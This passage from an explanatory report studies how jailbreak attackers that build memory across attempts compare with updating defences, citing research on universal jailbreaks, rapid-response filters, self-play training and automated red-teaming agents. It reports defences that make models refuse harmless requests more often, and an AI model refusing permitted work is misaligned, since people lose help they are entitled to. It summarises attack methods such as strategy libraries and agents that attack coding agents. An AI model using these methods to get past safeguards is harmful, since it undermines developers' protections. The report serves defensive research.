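Dollar cost is a partial measure of this automated work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Finding one that worked in every area tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude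 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with the same tools would cost more than $14,000.

The two strongest models clearly resist attacks that defeat the others, but FAR.AI's test can't show how well they would resist an attacker that learns. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI tested about 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques and deliberately left out attacks that adjust after a refusal. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well before anyone adapted the attacks to them. FAR.AI describes its results as a minimum standard. It found that expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

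Adaptive attacks on the strongest systems exist. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and planned to keep testing after release. This search may be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's test. The figure doesn't show how much computing an outside attacker would need, because a developer searching for many weaknesses needs far more than an attacker looking for only one.

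### Three shapes of growth

When the defence stays the same, an attacker's results can level off, improve slowly with more attempts, or become cheaper to achieve.

A plateau can reflect the attacker's limits or a shortage of remaining targets. The unchanged agent in *CyberEvolver* gained only 1.4 points after its fourth attempt, but the self-revising agent solved many more of the same targets, so the plateau reflected the unchanged agent's limits at least as much as the targets' security. MemoAttack levelled off because few requests remained. Zhang and colleagues found that it succeeded against MiniMax M2.1 on 75.3% of requests within 10 attempts and 96.7% within 20. Another 60 attempts produced no further successes on the remaining 3.3%.

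A success rate that rises slowly with more attempts or a larger token budget is not by itself evidence of learning, because agents that build no memory across requests can show the same pattern. With plain retries, the success rate of Wei and colleagues' hacking agent rose from 75.4% after five attempts to 80.6% after ten, roughly in line with their formula for repeated attempts. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added a similar number of points on hacking tasks. AutoDAN-Turbo, the only one of these three systems that was building a memory across requests, raised its success rate against Llama 3 70B from 46.0% after 25 attempts per request to 63.8% after 125, or less than 0.2 points per extra attempt.

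The clearest example of attacks needing fewer attempts over time is MemoAttack's run of 400 requests, in which the average fell from 19.7 attempts per request to 10.9. If the start-up attempts that Zhang and colleagues report are included, the average was about 43 per request after the first 50 requests and 17 after all 400. A defender who tracked only whether attacks eventually succeeded could miss this change.

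Learning can use more queries than it later saves. AutoDAN-Turbo used 50,000 queries to learn, and with its finished library it would need about 1,100 successes to save that many compared with PAIR or TAP. That is nearly three times the number of requests in HarmBench.

These results don't establish a general scaling law for attacker memory. The curves measure growth against different variables: repeated tries at one target, compute used within a single try, and experience from earlier requests. MemoAttack's long run measures experience most directly, but it covers only one target model and one order of requests, and it doesn't include a memory-free attacker for comparison.

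The run is also much too short for a reliable forecast. After 10,000 requests, the agent would need about 5 attempts per request if the average kept falling along a power law drawn through the first 50 and last 200 requests, but about 11 if the average had already levelled off.

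## How often defences need updating

An attacker's stored experience loses value when defenders make a change that stops it from working. Defenders can make some changes faster than others. A company can replace a filter within days, while a fix to widely used software may take months to reach everyone who needs it.

### Retraining, filters and patches

The times in this table are rough and vary a great deal between organisations.

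| Update | Who makes it | How long it takes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model | The model's developer | Usually weeks or more, including testing | General ability, answers to harmless requests, older protections |
| Changing a filter | The developer, or a company that uses the model | Hours to days | Answers to harmless requests |
| Patching software | The software's maker, then every organisation that uses it | Often days to write and weeks to install | Other programs, or the service during installation |

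Only someone who controls a model's weights can retrain it, so a company that rents a model has to wait for the developer to do it. Retraining can also undo existing protections. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence may degrade after a model update, and recommends treating every update as a security event that calls for new tests.

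A filter is a separate program, usually much smaller than the model, that screens requests or replies. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) studies a filter in commercial use that has only 1.7 billion weights. Filters take little computing power to retrain, so their designers can schedule regular updates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) discusses retraining a jailbreak filter weekly, monthly or every two months, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence whose user sets the interval.

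A patch protects an organisation only after the organisation installs it. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, and Google has described a tool that worked out attacks from newly published fixes. Publication can therefore increase the risk for organisations that are slow to install the patch.

### A simple estimate of exposure

The following sum is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose defenders start a round of updates every T days, discover weaknesses evenly through the cycle, and need another d days to finish each fix. On average, a weakness waits T/2 days for the next round and then d days for the fix, so

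average exposure = T/2 + d.

If each fix takes two days, the average exposure is 17 days with a 30-day update cycle, 5.5 days with a 7-day cycle and 2.5 days with a daily cycle. Moving from weekly to daily updates therefore saves only three days and requires seven times as many updates. With a short cycle, most of the remaining exposure comes from the time each fix takes.

This calculation counts only the days after defenders discover the weakness. If attackers had already been using it for 30 days, total exposure would be 47 days with monthly updates and 35.5 with weekly ones. Weekly updates would then reduce exposure by about a quarter instead of two thirds, and noticing attacks sooner might help more.

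The sum also assumes that each update fixes the weakness, but an update may block only the examples that defenders have seen. Suppose a weekly update takes effect immediately, and an attacker needs one day to find a variation that gets through. The system is exposed for six days out of seven. If a broader update raised the attacker's search time to five days, the system would be exposed for only two days out of seven, so broadening updates can reduce exposure more than making them more frequent.

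After a defence is updated, memory could help an attacker find a variation of an earlier attack faster. But MemoAttack's target never changed, so its results don't show how much of this benefit would remain after an update.

### What happens to stored attacks when the target changes

*Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists failure after a model update as one of the main weaknesses of existing jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues, who built JailExpert, also say that attack templates become obsolete when models change. If so, even a modest update can force an attacker who stores only finished messages to start again.

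Han and colleagues propose an attacker that keeps general strategies as well as successful messages. They report success rates up to 11 points higher than earlier methods, with up to 7.9 times fewer queries. These figures compare the attacker with other attacks but don't measure how well its stored experience works before and after an update to the same model.

Tests on different models give some indirect evidence of whether an attack library would still work after a defence update. AutoDAN-Turbo's frozen library lost little effectiveness on models it had not learned on, which suggests that general strategies can still work when the target changes. But a model from another company was not designed to resist that library, whereas a developer may retrain a model specifically to block the attacks the developer has seen. These tests could therefore overstate how well a library would work after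 an update.

To measure this directly, researchers could let an agent build a memory against one version of a model, then test the agent on the next version both with that memory and with an empty one. Comparing the number of attempts would show how much of its advantage the attacker had lost to the update.

### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) argues that attackers gain a growing advantage if they learn from every attempt while the defence learns nothing. In its tests, AutoDAN-Turbo and another adaptive attack got past two static defences. One of these is static even though it looks up safety rules in a stored memory.

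Researchers have tried several ways of making the defence learn too. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that people had publicly broken leading defences within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking the whole class each one belongs to, instead of trying to build a defence that never fails.

Peng and colleagues' best method takes one successful example of each kind of attack and has a language model write many similar ones, with up to 1,000 tries per kind. It then retrains a filter on these examples together with ordinary requests. In tests of six kinds of attack against three models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the kinds the filter was trained on, and more than 15-fold on variants it was not trained on.

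Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers retrained the filter only on the original examples and about 1.3% when they added the full set of generated examples. This is direct evidence that a fast update can still be too narrow. A simpler defence, which searched for suspicious patterns of text, also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on the variants.

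After retraining, the filter refused only slightly more harmless requests. The increase may be larger in practice, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations.

The attacker in this experiment did not learn from the new filter, because the researchers chose the unseen variants in advance to imitate what people might try next. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it. Rapid response also depends on detecting jailbreaks after they succeed, so it offers little protection if a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

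### Training the attacker and defender together

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes Safety Self-Play, a method in which one model learns to attack and defend at the same time. The model writes a jailbreak and answers it, then a judge scores the result. A higher score for the attack means a lower score for the defence. The program stores cases in which either side did badly and returns to them in later training, favouring the hardest and the least practised. It removes a case once the model handles it well.

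The researchers trained four small open models in this way and tested them with six published attacks. The attacks succeeded 1.3% to 8.8% of the time, compared with 32% to 96% against the original models. One result is uncertain because it appears as 5.1% in one of the paper's tables and 10.1% in another.

The defence faced a learning attacker only during training. Its weights stayed fixed afterwards, and none of the six attacks in the results kept a strategy library. The paper mentions AutoDAN-Turbo when describing the tests, but the main table has results for TAP instead. Wang and colleagues say longer studies are needed to establish how well the defence holds up against future attacks.

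Training against a changing attacker still seems worthwhile. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that it produced more robust defences than training the defender alone against static attacks. After training ends, though, the model's defences stay fixed until someone trains it again.

Retraining also had a clear drawback. Wang and colleagues describe the models' abilities as largely preserved, but scores fell in all 18 comparisons they report, which cover mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The average loss was about five points, and the largest was 9.2. The retrained models also refused about a quarter of a set of safe requests that often provoke refusals. The other defences in the comparison led to more refusals, but the paper gives no figure for the original models, so it's unclear how many of the refusals the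 retraining caused.

### A defence that writes its own rules

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives the defence a persistent memory, which starts empty. When an attack succeeds, a model writes a rule describing the method of attack rather than the forbidden topic. For later requests, the program identifies the method and retrieves at most two matching rules, which specify whether the model should refuse. Jailbreak agents store strategies in a very similar way.

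The defence was tested on three models with harmful requests from AdvBench, disguised by four published methods. It cut the attacks' success rate from between 5% and 58%, depending on the model and method, to between 0.1% and 3.5%. The requests arrived in batches of 20, and on Gemini 3 Flash the success rate was close to zero from the second batch onwards.

This test favours such a defence because each method disguises hundreds of requests in much the same way, so one good rule can block nearly all of them. The lowest figures are also puzzling. The system has to record a successful attack before it can write a rule, and even one success among AdvBench's 520 requests would give a rate of 0.2%. The figures may be averages over several runs, or the judge that produced the final scores may have classified some attacks differently from the one inside the system.

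Hu and Hooi say the defence also withstood an attack designed to avoid triggering its rules, but they give no figures. They did not test an attacker that keeps its own memory and adapts as the rules accumulate.

The rules also made the system more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, refusals rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after the system had learned from all four kinds of attack. Hu and Hooi nevertheless write in the abstract that refusals don't increase as the memory grows. They blame the component that identifies attacks, which mistakes innocent wording for a known method. That may be right, but the mistakes do harm only when the memory contains rules to apply. The defence also makes about three times as many model calls per request and takes 43% longer to answer.

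*DARWIN* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. Its attacker has a growing pool of strategies, and the attacker and a filter take turns improving. But a real attacker wouldn't wait for its turn, and could make thousands of attempts between updates or save a successful attack until after the next update.

### Finding weaknesses before attackers do

Defenders can also use agents that learn to attack. This could shorten the delay between attackers discovering a weakness and defenders finding out about it, a delay the exposure sum does not include.

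*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searches recent research for new jailbreaks, writes working versions, tests them and adds the successful ones to its library. It records how well each attack works, alone and in combination, and uses those records to choose later attacks. The researchers gave it four existing attacks, and it added eight more.

On 240 HarmBench requests, the agent succeeded on 82% against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo. On GPT-4o it did worse than AutoDAN-Turbo, with 69% against 76%. The largest relative difference was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it succeeded on 28% and no other method exceeded 14%. Additions to its attack library accounted for part of its performance. With only the attacks that people had supplied, its success rate on Llama fell to 75%.

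The main appeal for a defender is that the tests keep up with published research without anyone programming each new attack by hand. But anyone can read the same research, so a defender gains time only by testing and fixing faster than attackers can act on it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may find narrow weaknesses in one model, and that reading too much into its results could create a false sense of security.

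Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, try to record why an attack works, so that defenders know what to repair. Before each attempt, their agent has to state its explanation and what evidence would disprove it. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations. These explanations could be particularly useful after an update, because they give testers something to test when a stored message stops working. Testers can't tell from the failure alone whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the wording no longer suits the target.

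The targets were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each run with three open-weight models. With one attempt at each new task, the system succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. However, attacks already published with the benchmarks did better than that rival, averaging 37.0%. The system also used a stronger model than its rivals to search for attacks. When the researchers gave it the same model and tested it on one target, it tied with the best rival on one benchmark and led by about one point on another and about 11 on the third.

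The explanations worked fairly well on models other than the ones they were learned on, averaging 88% of the success rate that each target's own explanations achieved. Results varied widely between models. Explanations learned on DeepSeek did better against MiniMax than MiniMax's own, while those learned on MiniMax succeeded on 43% of tasks against Kimi, compared with 71% for Kimi's own.

Mao and colleagues then used the explanations to design repairs, such as checking whether an agent has permission before it takes a sensitive action. On one benchmark, the repairs lowered the attack success rate by 41 percentage points, to about 35%. That was 14 points better than the best general-purpose filter. But they measured this by replaying old attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading. Searching for new attacks on the repaired agents would be a much better test.

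### Time to exploitation and time to patch

Attackers can now often exploit software vulnerabilities before a patch is available. According to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026), the security company Mandiant estimates that exploitation begins an average of seven days before the patch appears. In 2018, the average was 63 days after disclosure.

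No patching schedule can prevent attacks that start before the patch exists. But the figure is an average over flaws that attackers used, and a few that they exploited secretly for months can pull it down. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) shows how uneven such data can be. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days, while the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days.

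Rapid7 counted 146 serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 but equal to only 0.8% of disclosures. Organisations therefore have good reason to patch a few flaws extremely quickly and leave many others for later.

In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the most urgent security flaws within three days. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists four criteria for urgency: whether the flaw is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers already use it, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

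Many organisations patch much more slowly than this. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the government's list, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures cited by CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. AI tools that find more flaws will add to this backlog unless maintainers can write patches, and organisations install them, at the same pace.

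If each fix takes 43 days, the exposure sum comes to 58 days with a monthly cycle and 46.5 days with a weekly one. Cutting the time per fix to three days while keeping the monthly cycle would reduce it to 18 days. For an organisation this slow, installing fixes faster would help far more than scheduling them more often.

An urgent patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so the CISA order requires agencies to check whether attackers have used the most urgent flaws on their systems.

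### FlipIt and the timing of resets

Well before language models, researchers studied when to reset a defence. In 2012, van Dijk and colleagues introduced a game called FlipIt, which *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) traces to an attack on the security company RSA. A defender and an attacker compete for control of something, such as a password or a computer. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but each move has a cost. Under the rules given in *BG-FlipIn* (2025), neither player knows who is in control until they move.

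In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from random starting points. Suppose the defender resets the system every D days and the attacker retakes it every A days, where D is no longer than A. Each successful attack lasts until the next reset, an average of D/2 days, so the attacker has control for a fraction D/(2A) of the time. If the attacker moves every 30 days, a monthly reset leaves it in control 50% of the time, and a weekly reset reduces that to about 12%. If the attacker moves weekly and the defender monthly, the attacker has control about 88% of the time.

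Resets also cost something. If each costs the defender as much as losing control for c days, the average loss per day is

D/(2A) + c/D,

which is lowest when D = √(2cA). As an illustration, if a reset costs as much as half a day without control and the attacker returns every 30 days, the defender should reset about every 5.5 days. If the attacker returns four times as often, the best interval falls to about 2.7 days. The defender should therefore update about twice as often, not four times. If a reset costs more than half of the attacker's interval, no regular schedule is worth its cost.

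An attacker that learned a fixed reset schedule could act soon after each reset and keep control for most of the cycle. *QFlip* (2019), which applies machine learning to the game, notes that van Dijk and colleagues found an adaptive strategy that is the best response to an opponent who moves at regular intervals. Defenders can reduce this risk by varying when they reset.

FlipIt suits passwords and encryption keys better than it suits language models. A new password locks out someone who stole the old one, whereas a filter update may leave most of an attacker's methods intact. The standard game also assumes the attacker's cost and speed stay the same. An attacker with a useful memory might recover faster after each reset, but no experiment has measured how much faster.

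### The case against constant updating

Each update can introduce errors, and these can accumulate. For example, if each update to a filter wrongly blocked another 0.1% of legitimate requests and nobody removed old rules, monthly updates would block 1.2% more of these requests after a year, and weekly updates 5.2% more. Hu and Hooi's system removes duplicate rules and limits how many it keeps for each kind of attack, but they say it has no explicit way to prune rules or resolve conflicts between them.

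Proper testing also takes time. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, lost usefulness, cost and delay as well as attack success. A team that updates every day may have to skip some of these tests, and could then release a change that blocks one attack but lets an older one work again.

A defence that updates itself can also reinforce its own errors. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes a filter that labels new requests and then retrains on its own labels. The researchers found that this didn't corrupt the filter, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for regular retraining to keep up. Attackers that learn quickly could change their methods too fast for that, and a filter that labelled a new kind of attack as harmless would then train itself to let more such attacks through.

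The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the recent AI-driven attacks were new. For many organisations, installing existing updates is therefore more urgent than updating filters more often, which would not protect an outdated server.

Defenders can also update only after confirming a new threat, instead of on a fixed schedule. The filter in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* went through six rounds of updates this way. This avoids needless updates and the wait for the next scheduled one, but it works only if someone notices the attack. An attacker with a useful memory may be harder to notice, so these defenders still need to search for weaknesses themselves.
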